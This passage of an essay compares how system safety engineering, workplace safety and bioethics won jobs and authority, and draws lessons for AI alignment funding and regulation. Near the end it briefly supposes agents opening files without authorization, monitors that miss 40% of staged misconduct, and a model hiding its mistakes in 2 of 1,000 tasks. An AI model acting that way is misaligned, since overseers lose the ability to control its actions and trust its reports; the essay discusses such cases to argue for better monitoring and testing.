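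Even without a department of alignment, a patron could endow a chair in an existing computer science department by giving a sum whose investment income pays the salary. At a payout of 4% a year, the $5 million in the earlier example would provide $200,000 a year, enough for one professor indefinitely. If the terms name alignment as the subject, the university can't quietly turn the post into one for industrial ecology. The professor could reach students in other departments through secondary appointments, as at Boston University.

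The drawback of an endowed chair is that it produces work slowly. It provides five years of work in its first five years, while the same money spent on short contracts provides 25 in that time, and the chair takes 25 years to catch up. A new professor's first doctoral students would also take perhaps five years to graduate, by which time the techniques they first learned might be obsolete. A patron who thinks the most important alignment work must happen within a few years should therefore mostly pay for short contracts. One who expects the problem to last for decades has good reason to pay for chairs and to start early, since the Whitaker Foundation began making grants in 1976 and did not win over most of its universities until the 1990s.

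## Rules that create jobs: safety engineering

Foundations created posts for biomedical engineers by giving universities money. A government can also create posts by making a rule that employers can't follow without hiring someone. The US Air Force made such a rule for missile manufacturers in 1962, and Congress did something similar for employers in general in 1970. Both rules created lasting jobs, but critics doubt that they always rewarded skill.

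### The end of fly-fix-fly

Until the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards first and corrected the rest as they appeared in use. In aviation this became known as fly-fix-fly. Engineers flew an aircraft until it developed a fault or crashed, fixed the fault and flew it again. According to *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, the method worked best with "low, slow aircraft". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a persistent critic of the field's older methods, writes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that it also suits modern airliners fairly well, because their designs change so slowly that past accidents are a good guide to future ones.

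Under this method, the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, or roughly ten a week, and 8,547 people died in them. The losses were usually blamed on pilot error, but some engineers had long disagreed. As the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) recounts, William Stieglitz told a meeting of aeronautical engineers in 1946 that a manufacturer needed a safety group as much as an aerodynamics group, because safety was a specialism too. But no rule required manufacturers to follow his advice.

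Intercontinental missiles made the argument harder to ignore, since they had no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of entering service, four of 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests. One silo had a lift with counterweights that could help raise a fuelled missile for launch. Its designers had not considered that after a practice run, the crew would have to lower the missile with the fuel still in it. On the first attempt, the missile fell the last five feet and exploded. At another silo, staff continued a test against their safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile.

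On these projects each engineer was responsible for the safety of his own part, and many problems in how the parts worked together went unnoticed. Fixing them would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole system and rushed its successor, Minuteman, into service. Learning about safety from accidents was also unacceptable with nuclear weapons.

### What contractors had to deliver

In April 1962 the Air Force's missile division published its first specification for system safety, BSD Exhibit 62-41. That autumn the director of the Minuteman programme made safety work a required item in the contract. A 1963 specification extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics. MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the armed services, followed in July 1969, the same month as the Air Force's systems engineering standard.

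A 1977 revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), sets out in detail what a contractor on a major project owed the government:

- a safety plan, which the company submitted with its bid and which became part of the contract once the government approved it
- a safety organisation, with the qualifications, experience and training of the people in it
- separate hazard analyses of the original concept, each subsystem, the connections between subsystems, and the work of operating and maintaining the system
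- a summary report on the safety work in each phase of development, to help officials decide whether to go on

A company therefore needed somebody who could write such a plan before it could bid. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, most programmes needed only one or two system safety people in the government's office and four or five at the contractor during its busiest period, though a very large programme, such as the B-1B bomber, might need 30 to 40 in all. But the rule covered a great many programmes. A hundred ordinary ones would need 500 to 700 people at their peaks, or fewer if they shared staff.

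Training followed quickly. USC, where the Air Force was already paying for safety courses, started a master's degree in 1964 that led to graduate courses in system safety. The University of Washington offered a short course the next year.

Roger Lockwood of USC founded the field's professional society, the International System Safety Society, probably on 1 December 1963. The society also gives 1962 as its founding date, but its newsletter began in January 1964 and California chartered it that February. Safety engineers therefore had a society less than two years after the first specification, while systems engineers formed theirs about thirty years after the first university department in their field opened.

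Of the presidents the society lists up to 2015, only Lockwood and C. O. Miller, both of USC, had a university affiliation. Most of the others worked for contractors or the government. The American Society for Cybernetics had similar founders, but they had to persuade employers that they needed cyberneticians, whereas Boeing and Douglas needed system safety staff to win contracts.

### Rating a hazard

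Much of a system safety engineer's work is deciding which hazards matter most. The 1962 specification already sorted them by severity, and the 1977 revision added probability.

Suppose a fuel pipe on a transport aircraft runs above a hot duct, and one of its joints could leak. Under the standard, leaked fuel is a hazard, but fuel inside the pipe is not. A fire could destroy the aircraft, so the severity is category I (catastrophic), on a scale that runs to IV (negligible). Records from similar aircraft suggest that such a joint leaks at some time in an aircraft's life, so the probability is C (occasional), on a scale from A (frequent) to F (impossible).

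The standard lets a company turn these ratings into numbers and combine them. If the company scores severity from 4 down to 1 and probability from 6 down to 1, then multiplies the two scores, the leak gets 4 × 4 = 16.

The engineer then considers remedies in a fixed order: changing the design, adding a safety device, adding a warning and, as a last resort, relying on procedures and training. Moving the pipe below the duct would make it extremely improbable (E) that fuel reached anything hot, for a score of 8. An automatic shut-off valve would make it remote (D), for a score of 12. The company must first consider moving the pipe, even if the valve is cheaper.

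These scores depend heavily on judgement. Suppose the same aircraft has a hatch that constantly bruises mechanics' hands, a marginal but frequent hazard that scores 2 × 6 = 12. If the engineer had read the leak records more optimistically and rated the original pipe D, a fire that could destroy the aircraft would also have scored 12. The standard partly guards against this by requiring companies to eliminate or control every catastrophic or critical hazard. If they can't do so to an acceptable level, they must immediately take the alternatives to the government.

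### Whether it made aircraft safer

The most convincing evidence of skill comes from individual cases. A safety engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that if a radar circuit lost voltage, the aircraft would receive a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft types used the same system, so he checked with their staff. All three types quickly stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

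The statistical evidence that formal safety programmes prevent accidents is weaker. Through 1981, the Navy's F-14 fighter, which had such a programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 9.52 for the F-4, which flew somewhat similar missions without one. The Air Force Safety Agency, which promotes system safety, admits that this doesn't prove the programme worked, because the two aircraft differed in their technology, contractors and operating conditions. Stieglitz warned in 1946 that when an accident does not happen, nobody can prove which design feature prevented it.

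Even so, preventing a single crash would have paid for the F-14 contractor's share of the programme. That share cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft.

### The 1970 Act and its training centres

Workplace safety specialists protect employees from hazards such as machinery, falls and dust. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) calls workplace safety and system safety "almost totally different" fields, and different rules created the jobs in each. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to a regulator, OSHA, which could fine employers, so employers wanted people who knew its regulations. The Act also made a research agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), responsible for training an adequate supply of the experts that the law would require.

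NIOSH met this duty mainly by paying universities. It funded nine training centres in 1977 and, according to NIOSH's *Education and Research Centers*, now funds 18. The centres teach occupational medicine and nursing, safety, and industrial hygiene, which deals with exposure to hazards such as chemicals and noise.

The number of graduates is uncertain. In a blog post, NIOSH counted 11,618 trainees who graduated between 1977 and 2020, or about 270 a year, but its current page lists over 20,000 graduates of the centres since 1977. If both figures covered the same group, more than 8,000 people would have graduated since 2020, so the larger figure probably includes students whom NIOSH did not support. Most graduates seem to have used their training. NIOSH cites a 1995 inspector general's report that about 80% of those from its programmes went into the field.

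NIOSH has also compared the supply of safety professionals with demand several times. Safety+Health's *Survey results indicate upcoming safety professional shortage* describes a survey, published in 2011, in which employers planned to hire at least 25,000 safety and health professionals over five years, while universities expected to produce fewer than 13,000.

The shortage was probably smaller than this suggests. The same survey counted 36,070 safety professionals and industrial hygienists in December 2010, according to *The workforce numbers game*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN. The planned hires equaled nearly 70% of that number, so many of them must have been people changing employers. NIOSH, which funds the training, also had some interest in finding a shortage.

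Two other findings matter more for a new field. NIOSH expected many of the vacancies to go to people with no training in safety and health, so the law had created jobs that employers could fill without requiring that training. The Certified Safety Professional certificate, which is about as old as the Act, is voluntary. EHS Today reported that universities were cutting funding for their degree programmes, especially those without NIOSH funding. Forty years of demand created by law had not persuaded universities to take over the cost of these programmes, although they had done so in biomedical engineering.

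### When enforcement weakens

Some practitioners think the law made their colleagues complacent. In *Creative Destruction*, a 2003 ISHN newsletter, the editor Dave Johnson wrote that OSHA had become an "employment safety net" and had encouraged a "compliance-only mindset". Safety staff could get their way by citing a regulation and the fine for breaking it, so they had little practice persuading managers that their work was useful. When political pressure made regulators retreat in the 1990s, companies cutting costs started asking what safety staff contributed. One consultant told Johnson that many people in safety jobs should never have had them.

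Johnson relies on interviews and gives no figures for the job losses. He also accepts that the rules created many jobs and made workplaces safer. Some of his evidence suggests that the profession may have lost some posts because it had taught other people to do its job. Another consultant had manufacturing clients with no full-time safety professional, whose employees all took safety seriously. The consultant compared this to quality control, where supervisors and operators had taken over much of the work and quality had generally improved. The 2010 count also shows that the profession did not collapse.

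In 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, abolished military standards in favour of commercial ones, although no commercial standard for system safety existed. Leveson says the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, later returned in a "watered-down form". The Air Force Safety Agency describes a less drastic change, in which contractors could keep using the standard but officials generally needed a waiver to require it. It says this lasted until 2000, when a new version set the goals and left the methods to contractors.

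Leveson describes what can happen when an organisation decides it no longer needs as much safety work. The office in charge of the Titan rocket cut back on system safety during operations and in effect went back to fly-fix-fly, with a risk analysis that considered only problems from previous launches. Preparing the constants for the flight software had never caused trouble, so the office rated it as low risk. In 1999 an error in preparing them helped to put an $800 million satellite into a useless orbit, on a launcher that had cost another $433 million.

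The people who stayed in the field did not always use MIL-STD-882 thoughtfully. The Air Force Safety Agency's glossary defines "boilerplate" as requirements that someone has copied from old contracts without checking whether they are valid. A "smorgasbord" is a contract that includes every part of the standard whether or not the project needs it. Both practices were presumably common, since people had names for them.

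The standard has lasted, however. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, quotes a 2012 version and a 2020 Air Force instruction that sets out the duties of system safety specialists in detail. System safety has outlived its founders, but the Department of Defense was its first patron and is still a major customer, so nobody knows how well the field would do without military contracts.

### Leveson's argument with the older methods

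Leveson mainly criticizes traditional methods for focusing on parts that fail. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Failure mode and effect analysis starts from each part and traces the effects of its failure. Either could easily miss the problem with the silo lift, because its counterweights worked as their designers intended.

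In Leveson's own method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst maps who or what controls each process, then asks when each command would be dangerous even if everything worked. At the silo, the command to lower the missile was safe when the tanks were empty and dangerous when they were full.

Leveson also objects to the risk matrix, a grid that combines severity and likelihood much as the fuel example does. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately, because past events are a poor guide to a system built to replace ones that were no longer good enough. In 2003, however, she wrote that rough judgements of likelihood were usually adequate early in a design.

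*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) has an example based on the 1990s version of MIL-STD-882. One leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another loses ten pounds once a week. The small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week in total, yet it comes out as a medium risk and the other as a high one. This is a good reason not to treat the categories as measurements. But ten pounds of fuel leaking all at once could start a much worse fire than an ounce, so the matrix might still be right about which leak to fix first.

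Defenders of the risk matrix can reply that it was meant to be only one part of an assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it as a broad first look to identify serious hazards for closer study, and warns against using it alone on complex or high-consequence problems. This advice would answer most of the criticism if people followed it.

Some experimental evidence supports Leveson. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who had learned all three methods in tutorials identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with either older method, but needed more time. The experimenters still wanted to repeat the test with industrial experts. Because everyone had the training, the result does not show whether trained people do better than untrained ones.

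The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that existing practice, which he calls Safety-I, concentrates on what goes wrong, and that people should also study how work normally goes right, which he calls Safety-II. Leveson replied in 2020 that she had never come across an industry that worked like Safety-I, and that Safety-II would be "a giant step backward". Aven (2022) pointed out in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on these approaches covers risk only to a limited extent.

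Sixty years after the first specification, prominent people in safety still disagree about what safety engineers do, let alone what they should do. Cybernetics had equally basic disagreements and lost most of its American programmes, but safety engineers had contracts to fulfil despite theirs.

### Whom the AI rules will employ

Governments have begun to make rules for AI companies that could have a similar effect. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025. All developers of such models have to document them, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The testing overlaps a good deal with alignment research, while the documentation and reporting are more likely to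 create jobs for lawyers and compliance staff. The Act itself does not specify what training any of these people should have.

The American commitments are more explicit about hiring. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December. By then they are also to announce how they will introduce internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models", partly to prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

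The AI pledges resemble the 1977 standard, which also required a plan and a safety organisation, but they have much less force. A defence contractor without an acceptable plan could lose the contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the AI pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A contractor that could not control a serious hazard had to go to its customer, whereas each AI company will aim to have a committee of its own board review compliance. The US government could get closer to the older arrangement by putting similar terms into its contracts for AI systems.

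The commitments may not create many jobs either. If each of the six companies added ten people to its internal team and paid for ten auditors, that would create 120 jobs, far fewer than a hundred ordinary weapons programmes would have needed. A company that already employs safety researchers could also meet the first commitment by reorganising them.

Whether the new jobs call for alignment researchers or auditors depends on what the minimum standards require. Suppose a company uses a monitor to watch AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. In one month the monitor flags 40 of 10,000 sessions, and staff review all 40 within a day. An auditor can confirm this from the records, and the company passes. An alignment researcher might instead stage 50 sessions in which an agent opens files it is not authorized to open, and find that the monitor flags only 30. The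 company's records would not show that the monitor missed 40% of the staged misconduct.

Some of the work may suit system safety engineers better than either group. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method to AI, on the grounds that hazards can come from the system around a model as well as from the model itself. It cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Just as they would move the fuel pipe before fitting a valve, an engineer with this training might ask why the agent could open those files, and remove its access before anyone improved the monitor.

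A standard that required only a monitor and a review log would mostly create jobs for auditors. If it also required companies to report how much staged misconduct their monitors catch, they would need people who can write realistic test cases, and harder ones as the models improve. Companies will be tempted to make their own test cases easy, so outside auditors would need to be able to write them too.

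## Winning authority from an older profession: bioethics

Unlike system safety engineers, who mostly did work that nobody had done before, the founders of bioethics took up a subject over which doctors already had authority. American doctors had had a national code of medical ethics since 1847. By the late 1980s most medical schools taught ethics, largely in the bioethicists' terms, and most large hospitals had an ethics committee. It is much less clear that anyone had become better at deciding what to do for a patient.

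### Questions without a medical answer

In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, found a way to connect patients to a dialysis machine repeatedly, so that people with failed kidneys could go on living. His hospital had 17 places and far more candidates. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) recounts that Scribner realised medicine could rule out a few candidates but could not choose among the rest. He handed the choice to a committee that included a minister, a housewife, a banker, a labour leader and one surgeon. They considered each candidate's income, marital status, education and future potential. The committee became known as the "God Committee" when the press found out about it.

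In 1975 Karen Quinlan, aged 21, fell into a vegetative state after a drug overdose. Her parents eventually asked the hospital to take her off the respirator, and her doctors refused because they considered it euthanasia. The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1976 and said that such decisions should involve an "ethics committee". *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995) reports that the judges got this idea from a doctor's article and assumed that hospitals commonly had such committees, when almost none did.

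Scandals in medical research added to the demand for advice. In 1972 the public learned that government doctors had studied how syphilis progressed in about four hundred poor black men by leaving them untreated and uninformed about their disease.

### Two institutes and a textbook

By then a few theologians and philosophers were working on medical ethics full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the early money for the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The Kennedy Institute built a research library, edited an encyclopedia and produced television programmes.

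Early members of the Kennedy Institute also wrote the field's two most influential texts. The Belmont Report, which they prepared for a national commission on research with human subjects, rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four: autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice.

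Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would probably save her life. Beneficence favours giving it, and autonomy favours respecting her refusal. A student who knows these principles can explain the disagreement, but cannot tell from the principles alone which one should take priority. Some teachers therefore preferred to start from cases. According to *Bioethics Education*, the philosopher K. Danner Clouser thought that students who discuss enough detailed cases often arrive at general rules by themselves.

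Muehlhauser estimated in the Open Philanthropy study that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Whitaker Foundation later spent more than $710 million on biomedical engineering, and inflation explains only part of the difference. Bioethicists needed no laboratories and had less competition. American medical schools did not require ethics courses, so there was no market for textbooks and doctors had not written any. When the schools started teaching the subject, Beauchamp and Childress's book was already available. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with the size of the effect.

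### How fast it spread

The philosopher Robert Baker gives the best-known figures for the growth of bioethics in *Before Bioethics* (2013), a history that Open Philanthropy quotes at length. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, Baker writes, 84% did. The share of hospitals with ethics committees rose even faster, from 4.3% in a 1983 survey to 60% in 1985.

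Both comparisons exaggerate the change. *Bioethics Education* and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) give what seems to be the same 84% figure, dated 1985, as the share of schools that taught "human values" in some form during the first two years. That is a much looser category than a required ethics course. In 1989, 43 of 127 schools had a separate required course, and 100 covered ethics within other courses. The change over seventeen years was still large, but most schools had added ethics to existing courses.

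The figures for hospital committees come from two different surveys. The 4.3% is from a survey of hospitals with more than 200 beds, and the 60% is from a hospital association's series. Heitman reports that the share in the same series was 26% in 1983, so it slightly more than doubled in two years, whereas Baker's figures imply a fourteenfold increase. Hospitals with committees may also have been more likely to reply, in which case even 60% is too high.

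Much of the growth in local committees between 1983 and 1985 was a reaction to the threat of federal intervention. In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination against the disabled. Doctors' and hospitals' associations sued to overturn the rules and offered local committees as an alternative to federal investigators. The courts struck down the rules, and Congress gave committees a role in the law that replaced them.

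In late 1990 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, announced that hospitals must have some "mechanism" for considering ethical issues in patient care. From 1 January 1992 they needed a committee or something similar to be accredited and to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. (Baker dates the standard to 1988, but he may mean an earlier recommendation.) By the end of the 1990s, more than 90% of hospitals had committees.

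Congress had considered a similar requirement in 1990 but dropped it because committees were new and their effectiveness was unknown, as it still was in 1992.

Maryland offers a rough test of what a legal requirement adds. It required hospitals to set up committees in 1987, and two years later 55 of the 63 hospitals in a survey had one. Neighbouring Virginia and Washington, DC, had no such law. Only 29 of 114 hospitals in Virginia had a committee, but 14 of 18 in Washington did. The law probably mattered most for hospitals that would not otherwise have set up a committee, and many administrators in Virginia and Washington said they saw no need for one.

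### Baker's vacuum

Baker mainly asks why American doctors lost their authority over medical ethics. He thinks technology can't be the answer, because dialysis machines and respirators caused the same problems in Europe. He blames the American Medical Association (AMA) for revising its code in 1903 to let each doctor interpret it according to his own conscience. The AMA then avoided authoritative statements on ethics for about seventy years. When judges, legislators and officials needed answers, the profession had none, so they turned to philosophers, theologians and lawyers.

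Baker argues that medical societies in Europe never gave up the subject and so kept their authority over it. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. The British National Health Service limited dialysis to younger patients without telling the public. This solved Seattle's problem without a committee, but the secrecy counts against leaving such decisions to the profession.

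The historian James Mohr finds Baker's argument largely persuasive. In a review, *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, he objects that Baker never makes clear who belonged to "the profession" at any given time, and that Baker traces what the codes said without finding out whether they changed what doctors did. If doctors mostly ignored the code before 1903, weakening it may not have mattered much. The second objection may weaken Baker's argument less than it seems to, because a judge looking for guidance needs a position to cite, whether or not most doctors live up to it.

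The Quinlan case fits Baker's argument less well. According to Aulisio, her doctors' refusal matched the AMA's own position at the time. The court had a medical opinion and ruled against it. So doctors lost some of their authority because judges disagreed with them, and they might have lost that case even if the AMA had said more.

It is also hard to isolate the AMA as the cause by comparing the United States with Europe, because the United States differed in other ways. *Medical Ethics, History of the Americas* traces bioethics partly to social, religious and moral attitudes in American life. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, mentions political changes in the provision of health care and the influence of the two institutes and the hospital committees. He also cites a study that credits Dutch ethics committees with considerable influence, so the Dutch may not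 have managed entirely without them.

Baker's later book, which Maehle was reviewing, gives more credit to dissenters within medicine. In the 1960s Maurice Pappworth in London and Henry Beecher at Harvard, both doctors, criticised colleagues for experimenting on patients without valid consent. The outsiders therefore had help from inside the profession, and one thing they offered was a way to make consent routine.

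Doctors also got something in return for the authority they gave up. According to Mohr, Baker thinks bioethics lasted because its answers worked, at least in the short run. Doctors had once faced an impossible question when a patient's heart was beating but the brain had stopped functioning. With an accepted definition of "brain death", they could turn off the respirator with some legal protection and say that people with no stake in the matter had approved.

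### Who gives the advice

Bioethicists now dominated the textbooks, but someone still had to give advice in individual cases, for example to the family of a dying patient. Hospitals call this ethics consultation. A doctor, nurse, patient or relative who faces a hard decision or a disagreement asks for help, and one or more people from the ethics service talk to those involved.

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) compares two surveys of random samples of 600 American general hospitals, one from 1999–2000 and the other from 2017–2018. In both, Ellen Fox and her colleagues questioned the person most involved in ethics at each hospital.

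| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Median consultations per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Consultations nationwide in a year (estimate) | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants who were doctors or nurses | 65% | 47% |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Consultants who learned under an experienced supervisor | 41% | 40% |
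| Consultants who learned without such supervision | 45% | 41% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28% | 19% |

The rise from 5% to 8% could easily be due to chance. In 2018 philosophers and people described as ethicists together made up less than 5% of consultants. The accreditors required a mechanism but did not require trained people to run it, so hospitals mostly filled the seats with existing staff. Israel had a similar experience after making committees compulsory by law. A national survey there, *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*, found that 55% of committee members had no ethics training.

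Consultants get little practice as well as little training. About 27,000 Americans did the 68,000 consultations, or about 2.5 consultations per consultant. Several people usually take part in each one, so the typical consultant sees more than that, but probably not enough to learn quickly from experience. In 1995 Heitman warned that hospitals that set up committees mainly to satisfy accreditors were unlikely to have active ones for some time. More than twenty years later, 27% of services in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had done no consultations in the past year.

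Hospitals with at least 500 beds, by contrast, had a median of 32 consultations, and individual consultants handled about 40% of their cases. The share of survey respondents whose main job had "ethics" or something similar in its description rose from 4% in 2000 to 24% in 2018. An occupation seems to be forming in large hospitals, about half a century after the first institutes opened.

A nurse with twenty years in intensive care may be a better ethics consultant than someone with a doctorate in philosophy. Hospitals could find out by evaluating their consultants, but fewer did so in 2018 than in 2000. The professional society for bioethics has recently begun to certify consultants.

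### What trials have found

There is little agreement on what medical schools' ethics courses should contain or whether they work. Lakhan and colleagues describe a survey of American medical schools in 2000 that found 39 content areas across the schools' ethics courses, with an average of 13 per school. Some studies found that ethics teaching improved students' moral reasoning, and others found that it dulled their sensitivity to ethical problems. The studies measured ethical ability in different ways, so it is hard to say which were right.

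Ethics consultation has better evidence, because two groups ran randomised trials. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes the better known trial, which Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues published in 2003. Nurses in intensive care units at seven hospitals looked for adult patients whose treatment was causing a conflict over values, such as when a family wanted to continue care that the doctors thought futile. A computer then assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. The consultants talked with the people involved about the patient's wishes, the medical facts, and the relevant law and policy, and set out the options.

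Among patients who died in hospital, those whose doctors had been offered a consultation stayed an average of 8.66 days, compared with 11.62 for the others. They also spent about a day and a half less in intensive care and 1.7 days less on a ventilator. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which supported the trial, 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives agreed that the consultations were helpful.

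Of the 278 patients assigned to be offered a consultation, 211 (76%) had one, as did 77 of the 273 (28%) assigned to usual care. The offer therefore raised the share of patients who had a consultation by 48 percentage points. If consultations caused the whole difference of 2.95 days, and the shares were similar among those who died, then each extra consultation saved about six days (2.95 ÷ 0.48), and the headline result understates the effect of a consultation.

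A more serious problem is that the researchers averaged only over patients who died. Suppose ten patients in usual care die after 12 days. With consultation, the same ten still die after 12 days, but an eleventh, who would otherwise have gone home, dies on the first day. The average falls from 12 days to 11, although nobody has been spared any treatment. In the trial, 173 patients died in the consultation group and 156 in the usual-care group, or about 63% and 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Uday Nanavaty, the critical care doctor who reviewed the trial for Relias Media, pointed out that a larger trial might have shown it to be real. The most likely explanation is still that consultations helped families and doctors stop treatment sooner for people who were dying anyway.

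Schneiderman also worked on the later trial, whose results were disappointing. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues had a trained bioethicist join the care of patients who had been in one San Francisco intensive care unit for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. They compared 174 such patients with 210 who got usual care. Among the 108 who died, those with a bioethicist stayed in hospital for 23 days on average and the others for 21, a difference well within what chance could produce. Costs and satisfaction were also about the same.

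The two results are compatible. Like a mediator, a consultant may be useful when people are already arguing and have little to offer when they aren't. Neither trial tested whether the consultants' training mattered, since both compared having a consultant with usual care. An untrained but patient person who sat the family and the doctors down together for an hour might have done as well. To find out, researchers would have to send trained consultants to some conflicts and sensible but untrained volunteers to others. Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation* quotes Howard Brody, who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas, as saying that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved". His remark seems fair to committees and only slightly harsh on consultants.

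### Are there moral experts?

Both trials counted days partly because nobody had a list of the right decisions to compare with the consultants' advice. Some critics doubt that such a list could exist. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* sets out their reasons: ethics has no certain knowledge of the kind experts in other subjects have, reasonable people hold different moral views, and telling a patient what is right seems inconsistent with respecting her right to decide. On this view, a consultant should help people reach their own agreement. *The Failure of the Consult Model* uses Fox's first survey to argue that hospitals should consider replacing consultation with mediation.

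The opposing case requires only modest assumptions. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to get moral matters right. For such people to exist, it is enough that some moral claims are sounder than others and that people can be mistaken about them. Almost everyone assumes this when they argue about ethics. But it doesn't follow that philosophers are the experts. According to *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, only a few writers, among them Peter Singer, have argued that philosophers' moral judgements are more likely to be true. The committee philosophers interviewed for that study did not consider themselves ethics experts, but they thought their background gave them something to contribute.

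An invented case shows what that might be. A man is unconscious on a ventilator, and for a week his doctors have been asking his daughter what she wants them to do. A consultant points out that they should be asking what he would have wanted. The daughter remembers that he once refused the same treatment, which settles the matter. Spotting the wrong question is a skill, and a teacher could test it with written cases. But if she had no idea what he would have wanted, somebody would have to judge whether two more weeks on the ventilator were worth the suffering. It is much harder to tell who is good at making that judgement, because no later event will show whether it was correct.

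In practice, consultants do more than mediate, and many hospitals use them as if they had moral expertise, whatever philosophers say about it. In 2018, consultants recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and a range of acceptable ones in 50%. They made no recommendation in 4%, down from 13% in 2000.

### Who decides about AI safety

No group has settled jurisdiction over AI safety. For now AI companies make most decisions, because they choose the tests, see the results first and decide when to release a system. Governments have started to claim a share of those decisions. Many alignment researchers, perhaps most of the experienced ones, work for the companies and exert their influence as employees.

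If Baker is right, AI safety looks more like European medicine than American medicine. The AMA neglected medical ethics, whereas the leading AI companies hire safety researchers and publish safety policies. A profession that keeps working on a subject tends to keep its authority over it, so outside researchers who hope for an opening like the one bioethicists found in the 1970s could wait a long time.

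It makes sense for companies to do much of this work, because their researchers can study the newest models and fix what they find. But a company can also settle a question quietly, as the British health service did with dialysis. Suppose its tests show that a new model hides its mistakes in 2 of every 1,000 tasks. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will hide mistakes in about 2,000 of them, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The company's researchers have the technical skill to measure the rate, but knowing how to train the model gives them no special authority to make that decision. Scribner was in the same position, since he knew how to run a dialysis machine but not who should get one.

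Outsiders have a reasonable claim to a say in that second decision, but they are in a weaker position than the early bioethicists because they can't easily check the facts the decision depends on. A philosopher could learn what he needed to know about respirators from a library and a few conversations with doctors. Nobody can confirm the figure of 2 in 1,000 without access to the model, and the company controls that access unless a law or contract limits its control. Independent expertise in AI safety will therefore cost more than $20 million, and it will also require access to the models.

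Independent experts matter most after a serious accident, when judges and legislators will want advice quickly, as they did in the Quinlan case. If developers employ nearly all the experts, officials will have to choose between people with a stake in the answer and people who have never worked with the systems. Foundations were supporting bioethicists several years before the courts and commissions needed them, and that timing was probably the most valuable thing about their funding. A funder of alignment research could do the same by keeping some skilled people in universities or public institutes, even if they would usually get more research done at a company.

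Bioethicists did not stay independent either, since those who now work full-time in large hospitals advise the organisations that pay them. But hospitals give them some protection that AI companies could copy. In every hospital with an active service in the 2018 survey, anyone involved in a case could ask for a consultation, and only 2.4% of services required permission from the doctor in charge, down from 9% in 2000. An AI company could let any employee call for a safety review without the project leader's consent. It would also have to make sure people used this right, since half of the hospital services had three consultations a year or fewer.

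## Learning research under a mentor

Many American hospital ethics consultants learn the work without an experienced supervisor. Alignment organisations rely more on supervision because research judgement is hard to write down. Their usual method is the fellowship, a paid, fixed-term research placement under a mentor. Engineers have tried similar arrangements, including one that began in 1916.

### Four projects in a semester

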